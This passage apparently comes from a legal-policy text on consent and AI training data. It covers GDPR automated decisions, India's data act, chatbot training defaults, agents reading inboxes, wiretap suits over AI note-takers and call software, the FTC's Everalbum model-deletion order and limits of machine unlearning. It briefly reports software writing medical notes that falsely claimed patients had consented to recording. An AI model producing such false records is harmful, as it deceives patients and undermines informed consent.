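Once the program is on the market, the employer no longer needs Elena's consent to test it on her. The employer still needs a legal ground under the GDPR, which may again be legitimate interest, and must respect Article 22. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way, as rejecting a job or loan application normally would.

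The ban on letting software alone make certain decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to review the case, give their side and contest the result. Companies avoid asking for consent to train models because they have an easier legal ground, but a lender that wants software to decide alone may ask for consent to avoid the ban.

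The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because an employer may claim that a human decided even if a manager only glanced at the ranking and rejected everyone below the line. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The decision would still fall outside Article 22 if a manager read Elena's application and sometimes overruled the program.

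The Commission wanted to make automated decisions easier to justify under Article 22. The Council dropped that change in its first draft, and a later draft added a passage restating the right, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Parliament's draft also keeps the existing safeguards, so the Omnibus looks likely to change Article 22 less than the rules on training.

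### India, where there is no legitimate-interest ground

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act*, passed in 2023, has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground that Meta relied on. A company needs a person's consent unless one of a short list of "legitimate uses" applies, such as a medical emergency, a legal duty or certain employment purposes. The list does not include improving a chatbot, and a company cannot add to it by weighing its interests against other people's.

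Consent has to be free, specific and informed, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. An online shop in Pune that collected addresses to deliver parcels cannot train a model on its customers' orders until it asks for their consent again. Penalties can reach 2.5 billion rupees, or about $30 million.

However, the act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. One of its illustrations is a woman who blogs her views on social media. Most training on the public posts of Indian users would therefore fall outside the act, and the users would have neither a right to consent nor a right to object. The act also exempts research and statistics if nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people, and a developer might argue that training qualifies.

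The two systems therefore protect different people:

| Training data | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's own public posts | Legitimate interest, with a right to object | Outside the act |
| A cousin's public post about Priya | Legitimate interest, but doubtful if it reveals an illness | Priya's consent, because she did not publish it |
| Priya's orders from an online shop | Legitimate interest, if the shop passes the test | Fresh consent |

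India's rule is stricter for the shop, but the shop knows its customers and can write to them. The rule is close to unworkable for the cousin's post, since a developer who scrapes the web can't tell who Priya is or how to reach her. An Indian court that applied it strictly would face the same choice as the Cologne court, between banning most large models and finding a way around the law's wording. A ruling may take a while, because under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the act's main duties take effect only in May 2027.

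## Chatbots and AI agents, where data from use becomes training data

A chatbot company's customers produce new training data whenever they use its product, so a message written to get an answer can also help train a later model. The company deals directly with these customers, whereas a developer who scrapes a forum has no contact with the people who wrote the posts.

### From a question to the next model

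Suppose Leila gets an email from her brother Omar, who has been depressed since he lost his job. She pastes it into a chatbot and asks how to reply. The model's parameters do not change while it generates an answer, so this step does not train it on Omar's email. The company then stores the conversation, which is useful to Leila because she may want to return to it.

Training happens later and isn't needed to answer Leila. Engineers gather stored conversations, remove some of the personal details and use the rest to adjust the parameters of a new model. After the company releases that model, it can use people's conversations with the model to train the next one.

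Conversations are useful for training because they show what people ask for and where the model failed to provide it. A user might write "warmer than that, please", which is feedback the model would be unlikely to get from a web page. Developers are also running short of other text. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers admit they have already scraped as much English from the web as they can. They add that people may reveal more in a chat than in a search query because a conversation draws out context. They also note that users upload documents, pictures and voice recordings.

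### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*). The setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on*). Anthropic began training on consumer chats with Claude under new terms in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new setting as a choice for users. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?* give the details.

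| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Training unless the user opts out | Training if the user allows it in the settings |
| Effect of switching it off | New conversations stay out of training | Old and new chats stay out of future training |
| Training that continues anyway | Whole conversations that the user has rated | Chats flagged for safety review, which may train safety tools |
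| Way to keep a single chat out | Temporary Chat | Incognito chat |
| Business customers | No training unless they opt in | Separate commercial terms, outside the 2025 change |

If Leila allows training, Anthropic may keep her chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed. If she deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days and does not use it to train future models. But the chat stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

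Some exceptions to the training opt-out are easy to miss. If Leila has opted out in ChatGPT but presses "thumbs down" because an answer about Omar was cold, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including Omar's email. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls for sharing a user's full working environment, which the ChatGPT switch does not affect. Authorised staff may also read chats for several purposes, including improving models if the user has not opted out. OpenAI therefore asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used".

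Google and Meta have far more data from their other products. King and colleagues found that both companies reserve the right to use it to train models or personalise chatbots. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* confirms that Meta's training in Europe uses public posts and chatbot conversations but not private posts.

### What the Stanford researchers found

King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. They read each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find documents that appear only when people sign up or change their settings. They then sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law.

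All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. Four appeared to train on children's chats. Users had to consult at least six documents to understand OpenAI's rules.

The study covers companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies did, and some policies have changed since. For example, OpenAI now lets parents decide whether a linked teenager's chats can train its models. But the main finding still held in September, when Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots trained on consumer conversations by default.

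### Agents that read the inbox

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using other programs, for example by searching an inbox and booking a train. If Leila connects one to her email, she no longer needs to paste Omar's message. The agent can read it, along with everything else he has sent her.

Users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, can connect it to their Gmail, Photos, Contacts, payment details and other data, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*. The data can include other people's addresses and birthdays, as well as "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Google uses it to personalise answers and to improve its services, "including training generative AI models, for everyone".

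*Gemini could be poking through your emails* (Hively, 2026) reports that Google also says Gemini doesn't learn directly from a user's inbox. Both statements could be true. If Gemini quoted Omar's email in an answer to Leila, for example, Google could train on the answer without training on the inbox, though Omar probably wouldn't care much about the difference.

The uses of a person's data can also grow after they connect an account. In October 2026 Google clarified that it could use information from connected Gmail and Photos accounts to personalise advertising. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, explains that this does not happen by default, but connecting the apps to certain Google services could change that. Users can disconnect the apps, although data Google has already saved may remain in their search history. Someone who connected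 their inbox to get help with a holiday may not think of that as agreeing to personalised advertising.

### Private messages and the Irish regulator

On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta and other large technology companies, announced that it had stopped several companies' plans to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private message services. According to the commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), the companies committed not to do this after extensive talks. The commission said that such training breaks the GDPR and is "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users".

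Non-users are central to its reasoning. When Leila connects an agent to her inbox, she makes a decision about Omar's messages too. He probably doesn't know that she uses an agent, let alone that a company might train on what he wrote about his depression. Even if Leila read all the terms and gladly agreed to them, that would not mean Omar had consented. The argument resembles the one about Ana's diary, where her permission to read it did not cover her sister's secrets.

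Omar could hardly protect himself by avoiding agents. If he writes regularly to 20 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of connecting an agent to their inbox, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. At 10 percent each, it is about 88 percent. The commission reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, but Omar can't use an opt-out attached to Leila's account. Some companies address people like him, such as Anthropic in its "Non-User Privacy Policy", but he wouldn't think to read it unless he suspected that his messages had reached Anthropic.

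The commission has not named the companies, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, so outsiders cannot check who promised what. Its position on health data and other sensitive categories is also less strict. Companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", so a company that thinks it complies could go ahead. The plans the commission stopped involved messages that agents or similar tools had extracted. It is less clear whether the promises also cover an email that Leila copies into a chat herself, though Omar's interest in keeping it private is the same.

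The statement is about training, so agents can continue to read Omar's emails to help Leila. The commission is still examining that use with other European regulators. Britain's ICO is also turning to agents, after getting ten AI developers to change how they handle data. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes one official, Richard Nevinson, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

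### Eavesdropping and the ability to train

American plaintiffs have sued under much older wiretapping laws. In California, a company's right to listen to a conversation can depend on whether it is able to train AI models on that conversation.

Section 631 of California's penal code forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit "without the consent of all parties". People taking part in the conversation are exempt. In one old case, a man who recorded his own telephone call was not eavesdropping, because the other speaker knew he was listening. In another, a woman let someone else listen secretly while she talked to her former husband, and the court held that the listener could be liable.

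When an AI company handles calls for a shop, some judges treat it as an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the calls for its own purposes. Others treat it as a secret listener if it could use the calls that way, even if it doesn't.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerned this choice. Google sold call centre software that transcribed conversations and suggested replies to staff. Customers of Home Depot, Hulu and other businesses complained that nobody had told them Google was listening to their calls, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. Google answered that it had only supplied a tool, and that it could train on the calls only if the businesses gave permission. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that she held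 it was enough for the callers to allege that Google was able to improve its models with their calls, whether or not it had done so.

Six months later, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), another judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this reasoning to a pizza order placed by phone. Eliza Taylor had called a Domino's restaurant and given her name, address and card number to an automated voice run by ConverseNow. The company handles millions of restaurant calls a month and had advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing them. The judge treated ConverseNow as a third party because it might use details of the call for its own purposes, and she let Taylor's claim under section 631 go forward.

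The wording of section 631 is a good argument for the capability test. One clause forbids listening without consent, and a separate clause forbids using what the listener learned. If listening were illegal only when the listener also used the information, the second clause would add little. The case of the former husband also supports the test, because the court did not ask what the secret listener meant to do with what she heard.

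Almost any company that processes calls could use them for something else if it chose. Under the test, a vendor that promises its customers never to train on their calls, and keeps the promise, might therefore face the same claim as one that trains on every call. This gives vendors a reason to make training technically impossible, but less reason to promise not to train.

Rulings elsewhere have differed. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 ruling in San Diego that followed the capability test against Invoca, which analyses customer calls. In January 2026 a judge in Illinois dismissed a claim against RingCentral, whose software transcribed calls to dental clinics. That claim relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business.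 The judge reasoned that transcribing and analysing calls was part of RingCentral's ordinary business because it sold an AI-powered telephone service.

### Note-takers in meetings

AI note-takers, which transcribe and summarise online meetings, raise the same problem as Omar's emails. One participant installs the software, and it records everyone.

Federal law generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one person in it consents, unless the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the people suing Otter.ai, a popular note-taking tool, rely on this exception. They argue that Otter recorded them to take their words and train its speech recognition for profit, and that this was itself a civil wrong. If courts accept this argument, one person's consent would not make it lawful to record a conversation for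 that purpose.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed under federal law, California's wiretap law and the Illinois biometric act. She found it plausible that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models, which could make it an eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

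A newer suit concerns Granola, which records sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises the complaint. On some plans, Granola allegedly trains on anonymised meetings unless its customer opts out, and the other people in the meeting cannot opt out because they have no account. Granola offers notices for meetings, but the customer has to turn them on.

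Bleicher and Landis also describe a caller to a Chipotle restaurant who heard a notice that her call "will be recorded". She says she did not learn from this that SoundHound, an AI company, had answered and would keep the conversation to improve its models. Her complaint seems fair, because most people who hear such a notice probably imagine a manager checking how staff treat customers.

Some patients in California claim that software recorded their medical appointments without permission and produced notes falsely stating that they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

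Most of these rulings have come at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In September 2026, Google was again asking the court to dismiss *Ambriz*, this time in response to the third amended complaint (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026). The callers argue in their brief that Google cannot rely on the privacy policies of the businesses they rang (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026).

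Plaintiffs in federal court also have to show a concrete injury. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's access to Gmail because the users could not identify any personal information that it had read. They could also switch the feature off, so they had no standing to ask for an order against it. The users have since amended their complaint. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* criticises the capability test on similar grounds, since a mere ability to misuse data may injure nobody. Other cases may depend on the type of phone used. After a victory for Papa John's, Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises companies to check whether their call centres use landlines or mobile phones.

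*AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok are now before the courts. A user like Leila may find such claims harder to win, because she knows she is writing to a chatbot and its maker looks like a party to the conversation. Omar has a stronger argument that someone secretly listened in, but he might have to show that the agent read his email while it was being sent or received, and not a week later in Leila's inbox.

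### Encrypted messages and sealed hardware

Some messaging services, such as Signal and WhatsApp, avoid much of this because they cannot read their users' messages. Under end-to-end encryption, Omar's phone scrambles a message so that only Leila's phone can unscramble it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* explains that, under this standard, nobody else should be able to learn anything about the message's content, not even its first letter.

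An AI assistant needs the unscrambled text, so adding one to an encrypted chat could undo the protection. One solution is to run the model on Leila's phone. Omar's message then goes only where it would have gone anyway, and his position is much the same as if Leila had read it and written her own summary. This works only for models small enough to run on a phone.

Larger models have to run in a data centre, where some companies use sealed hardware, which processes data in a part of the chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see into. The phone can check which program is running there before it sends anything. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* accepts this arrangement as long as no third party can see or use the messages without breaking the encryption, and the system uses them only to fulfil the sender's request. Users still have to trust that the hardware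 has no flaws.

The second condition rules out training a model that other people will use, even if the training happens inside sealed hardware, because the model might reveal information from the messages to strangers. That would break the promise of encryption even if no employee had read them.

Sealed hardware might also help a company in court. Under California's capability test, a vendor that can show it cannot use conversations for its own purposes has a much better defence than one that has promised not to. It would be in a similar position to Samsung in Illinois, where the face templates apparently never left the phone.

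Group chats raise the question of who decides. If Leila, Omar and their mother share a chat and Leila wants an assistant to summarise it, the app could ask all three, but one refusal would deny the feature to everyone. It could leave out the messages of anyone who refuses, but the summary might make no sense. It could also let Leila decide alone. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends that assistants stay off until users turn them on, and includes group consent among the issues a careful design must address. Leila's decision alone seems acceptable if the summary is made on her own phone, but would be much harder to accept if a company could keep the messages.

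### Is an opt-out consent?

European law would not treat leaving an opt-out switch alone as consent, so companies there rely on legitimate interest instead. American companies have more freedom, but it is still unclear whether a user who leaves the switch alone has meaningfully agreed.

Defaults have a large effect on how much data a company gets. Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's users would refuse training if asked, but only 10 percent find the setting and turn it off. With training on by default, the company gets conversations from 90 percent of users, including the 50 percent who would have refused. If it had asked everyone, it would have got conversations from 40 percent.

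These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to think that many people miss the switch. King and colleagues point out that consumers rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand them, and that reading them all would take hundreds of hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) and James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026) both explain how to find the settings, which suggests that the settings are not obvious.

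The companies reply that users are in control and that everyone gains. Anthropic says that shared chats help it detect scams and abuse with fewer false alarms, and improve the skills of later models. OpenAI says that training on real problems makes its models more accurate and safer, and that it reduces personal information in the data before training. These benefits are real, and a user loses little if her chat about a recipe trains a model. But they are reasons to ask users for their data, and a company could ask with the setting off by default. OpenAI describes what happens "when you allow your content to be used", but a user who has never opened the settings has allowed it only because she didn't know she could refuse.

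The treatment of business customers weakens the companies' case further. OpenAI does not train on a law firm's conversations unless the firm opts in. This is sensible, because a firm has duties to its clients and would otherwise take its business elsewhere. But Leila's chats also contain other people's secrets, and the fact that his sister's account is a personal one doesn't make Omar any less exposed. The difference in treatment seems to come mostly from bargaining power.

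A question that users must answer before they continue is closer to consent than a switch in a menu, provided that neither answer is already selected and they lose nothing by refusing. Anthropic describes its 2025 change as users opting in, whereas King and colleagues include the company among the six that train by default. The wording and layout of the screen matter a good deal, as does what the company does later. Customers of the design company Figma are suing it, alleging that it changed its terms and then opted them into training on their work.

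Asking for consent would give companies less data and perhaps, as with the lung scans, a less representative sample. Users would also have one more box to click through, and many would do so without reading it. A company could reduce that problem by asking when it matters, for instance when Leila pastes in a long email that somebody else wrote. It could offer to answer her and keep the conversation out of training, which would protect Omar without anyone having to find him.

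## Everalbum and the problem of withdrawing consent after training

If Leila deletes a chat after it has been used to train a model, the model doesn't change. But in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete its models as well as users' photographs.

### What Everalbum told its users

Everalbum ran Ever, a free app that stored people's photos online to clear space on their phones. About 12 million people installed it. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, the company added a feature called Friends in February 2017 that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. The feature was on for all mobile app users, and they could not turn it off.

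In May 2018 Everalbum began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition to "create albums of you and your friends". It did not ask users elsewhere until April 2019. But from July 2018 a help page told those users that turning on face recognition meant they agreed to it and had "the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos", though most of them had not turned it on themselves. When the company did ask, roughly 300,000 people answered, and about a quarter of them refused.

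About 36,000 people closed their accounts. Everalbum had told customers that closing an account would permanently delete their photos, but it kept all the photos until at least October 2019.

### From photo albums to a product for other companies

The Friends feature first ran on publicly available software. Everalbum then developed its own, and between September 2017 and August 2019 it built four training datasets by combining millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets. It discarded the models trained on the first two. The third dataset excluded users in the places with stricter laws, and Everalbum sent the model trained on it to a US government laboratory for accuracy tests.

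The fourth collection included only people who had switched face recognition on or answered yes to the pop-up. Everalbum used the resulting model in the app and in Paravision, a business that sold face recognition to other companies for security, door access and payments. Paravision's customers never received users' photos.

The users in the fourth collection had therefore agreed to a pop-up that described photo albums. On O'Neill's account of consent, this does not mean they agreed to have their photos used to train a product for airports and office blocks. The friends in the pictures had not agreed to anything, unless the user had asked them.

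Both counts in the FTC's complaint against Everalbum concern false statements, one about users' control over the Friends feature and the other about deleting photos. The FTC did not allege that training on the photos was unlawful in itself. It would have had a much weaker case if Everalbum had published no help page and promised no deletion.

### The order to delete the models

Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly agreed to them, and any "Affected Work Product", which meant models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. An executive had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury.

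The definition covers models trained on photos of people who had consented, including the model Paravision sold. It also makes it unnecessary to determine how much the users' photos contributed compared with the public datasets.

In the future, Everalbum must tell users of its consumer software, separately from the privacy policy, every purpose for which it will use their faces, and get their express consent before training on them. The order does not require consent from other people in a user's photos, and it does not specify what happens to a model if a user later withdraws consent.

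Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the settlement because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2021) contrasts it with earlier settlements that had let Facebook and YouTube keep technology improved with unlawfully obtained data. Chopra regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. He also pointed out that the company had taken more care with residents of the three states that had biometric laws, so the people it deceived were Americans in other states.

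### Later orders

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Skadden (2021) presented the Everalbum order as a break with earlier ones, but Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from Facebook users through an app. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy.

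The remedy became more attractive to the FTC in April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the agency could not use one of its main legal powers to recover money. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) connects the ruling to the agency's greater reliance on deleting algorithms. Over the next three years the FTC imposed the remedy on Weight Watchers, which had collected children's health information, and on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had scanned shoppers' faces. In 2024 it also imposed the remedy on Outlogic (formerly X-Mode), which sold phone location data, according to Covington's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data* (2024). InMarket, an advertising company, had to destroy its location data and any products made from that data unless it obtained consumers' consent.

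The FTC has since become reluctant to order companies to delete models. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai, whose founder had written that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its sister company from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but does not require anyone to delete photos or models.

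On the day the FTC released that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) notes that the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. In June 2026 the FTC did order an education company to delete unnecessary data after a breach, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026), but the order covered records, not models.

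Clarifai deleted the OkCupid photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. By then the photos were 12 years old. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

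By contrast, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the payment company Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that predicted whether customers had enough money to pay for purchases in Apple's App Store. Another payment company, Kakao Pay, had supplied the data without proper consent. It first sent records of about 16 million people to build the model, then sent the data of some 40 million every day for nearly five years, including people with Android phones who had no use for the App Store.

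Kakao Pay challenged its own fine and lost in June 2026. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, quotes the Seoul Administrative Court as finding that customers had consented to identity checks and billing but not to the scores. The ruling concerned the sanctions against Kakao Pay and did not test the order against Alipay.

### Why training is hard to undo

While a system is in use, an Ever user can withdraw consent as simply as Daniel did at the office door. She switches off Friends, and the company stops measuring the faces in her pictures and deletes the embeddings.

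Removing the influence of Marta's photographs from the matcher is much harder. In the earlier example, the company trained on 20 photographs of each of a million people. With batches of 128, one pass takes about 156,000 adjustments, and forty passes take 6.25 million. Marta's photographs come up 800 times over the forty passes. Each time, they shift the parameters slightly, and every later adjustment starts from the shifted values. Even if the company had recorded her 800 contributions and subtracted them, their effects on millions of other adjustments would remain.

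In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) see no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable economic cost and environmental harm. They list this among the main obstacles to applying European data protection principles to data-driven systems. Engineers have several partial solutions.

In **full retraining**, the company deletes Marta's photographs, resets the parameters to random values and trains again. This removes her influence completely, but the company has to repeat the whole training run. Training Foresight took four days on eight graphics processors, or 32 processor-days. If one patient withdrew each day and NHS England retrained each time, it would need 32 processors running constantly. A health service could afford that, but training the largest chatbots takes thousands of processors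 running for weeks or months.

A cheaper policy is to collect withdrawals and leave those people's data out when training the next version, as Anthropic does with deleted chats. This costs almost nothing if the company was going to train a new model anyway. But people have to wait, and customers who downloaded the old model may never replace it.

The company can plan for withdrawals by sharding, which means dividing the million people into ten groups of 100,000 and training a separate matcher on each. At the door, the software averages the ten similarity scores. Marta's photographs have affected only one matcher, so if she withdraws, the company retrains only that one. It processes 2 million photographs forty times each, for a total of 80 million instead of 800 million.

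The saving shrinks when several people withdraw at once, because they will probably be in different shards. With *k* withdrawals, the chance that a particular shard escapes is 0.9 multiplied by itself *k* times, which is also the average saving:

| Withdrawals handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 59% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 12% |

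When Everalbum finally asked its users for consent, about 75,000 refused, which would have affected every shard. Sharding suits a company that gets few withdrawals and must act on each quickly.

It also makes the product slower and often less accurate, because the door has to run ten matchers for each visitor, each trained on a tenth of the people. This may matter little for common faces, since Öztürk and Marcel found that gains shrank beyond 100,000 people. It matters more for rare cases. The roughly 570 patients with a one-in-100,000 condition in Foresight's records would become about 57 per shard. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed the method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They measured retraining that was 4.63 times faster on shopping records, 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task.

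**Approximate unlearning.** The company can also try to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen Marta. The simplest method runs the training rule backwards on her photographs:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average slope of the error on her photographs

The plus sign makes the model worse at recognising her pictures. Engineers usually combine this step with ordinary training on other people's photographs so that the matcher keeps working. The process takes minutes or hours instead of weeks, but it is hard to confirm that the information is gone.

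Experiments on text-generating models suggest that much of the knowledge a model is supposed to forget often remains after unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits each, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding mostly cancelled the changes.

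Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested whether an attacker could recover facts that a model had been made to unlearn. They retrained models on some of the unlearned facts, then asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Most of the information was still in the parameters, and unlearning had only made it harder to access.

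Both experiments concern bodies of knowledge, which affect a model more than one person's holiday pictures do. Removing the influence of Marta's pictures might be easier, but it would also be harder to check, because they had so little effect on the model. An executive can swear that the company has deleted a file, but it is much less clear what an executive would be confirming by swearing that a model had unlearned Marta's pictures.

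A company can leave the model unchanged and add an output filter, a program that blocks answers containing certain details before they reach the user. If a chatbot has learned from a post by Jonas's sister that he had chemotherapy, a filter can stop it from mentioning his name and illness together. This costs little and works immediately. But users may get around the filter by asking in another language or describing Jonas without naming him, and anyone who copies the model's parameters can run it without the filter. The company also has to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten, much as Clearview needed photographs of the people who opted out.

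A filter cannot help Marta much, because a door matcher never displays anything about her.

**A searchable store.** The company can also keep personal records out of training and store them in a database instead. When a user asks a question, a program searches the database and adds the relevant records to the model's input for that answer. An assistant for Leila's email could work this way. If she deleted Omar's message, the assistant would no longer find it, but the company would still have to delete copies from its logs and saved answers.

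Keeping records in a database that the model can consult gives people nearly the same control over them as they have in deployment. This works when the model needs a particular fact, such as the date of Omar's interview, but not when it has to learn a pattern from many people. Foresight could look up one patient's history in a database, but it could not predict her heart attack without first learning from other patients who had one. The Ever app could keep the embeddings that grouped a user's photos in a database, but its ability to compute them came from training.

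### What the law requires after withdrawal

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If Marta had agreed to the training and withdrawn her consent a year later, the training would still have been lawful, but the company would have to stop using her photographs and erase them unless it had another legal ground for keeping them.

Whether it must also change the model depends largely on whether the model contains her personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and keeps only numerical relationships between them. On this view, people can object to what a chatbot says about them, but their right to erasure does not extend to the model. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, regulators instead judge each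 model by how easily someone could extract personal data from it.

The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better, because models do sometimes reproduce their training data. A right that did not cover a model's parameters would be of little use to someone whose address a chatbot reveals. But for the face matcher, the two approaches may lead to the same result. If no one can extract Marta's data from the parameters, the Board would also treat them as anonymous, and she could not demand any change to them.

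The practical test is therefore whether someone can extract Marta's data from the model, not whether her data helped to build it, which was the FTC's test for Everalbum. European regulators can order a company to delete a model, but the Board discussed that power as a response to unlawful training. A person who gave valid consent and later withdrew it has a weaker claim than one whom the company deceived.

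Letting companies keep their existing models when someone withdraws consent is fair to those that asked properly, since otherwise any one of a million people could force them to start again. But a consent form for training should then warn people that withdrawing will keep their data out of future models but probably won't change existing ones.

### Whom does deleting a model protect?

The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* called the Everalbum settlement crucially important because it required the company to delete the models as well as the photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep the most valuable thing it had made from them. Deleting the models also removes any faces they had memorised, and it should discourage other companies from training on data they obtained by deception.

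The law firm commentary *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* interprets the order as a punishment because the FTC never alleged that anyone had misused the technology itself. It adds that losing a model may hurt a company more than a fine would.

The order probably did not hurt Everalbum much. The company had closed the Ever app in August 2020, five months before the settlement, and continued as Paravision. In *Why We Are Closing the Ever Photo Storage Service*, Paravision had already promised to delete all of Ever's photos and train no more models on them. The order required the company to delete the existing models, but it could still train new ones on public datasets or photos from other sources, and its engineers kept what they had learned.

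Paravision changed its explanation of its success. In 2019 its website advertised one of the "largest, most diverse, proprietary tagged datasets in the world" and an accuracy of 99.84 percent, according to The Register (2019). A year later, when it closed Ever, Paravision instead credited "our strength in Deep Learning and AI". Each account suited the company at the time, because the data would have impressed customers in 2019 but had become an embarrassment by 2020.

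Both explanations are probably partly true. Experiments on Ever's photos would have shown the engineers which network designs and settings worked, and the engineers could reuse those in a model trained on other people's faces. They could also have used an old model to clean a new collection, for example by finding photos labeled with the wrong person's name. The order does not address either practice, so it is unclear whether the new model would count as developed "in part" with users' biometric information.

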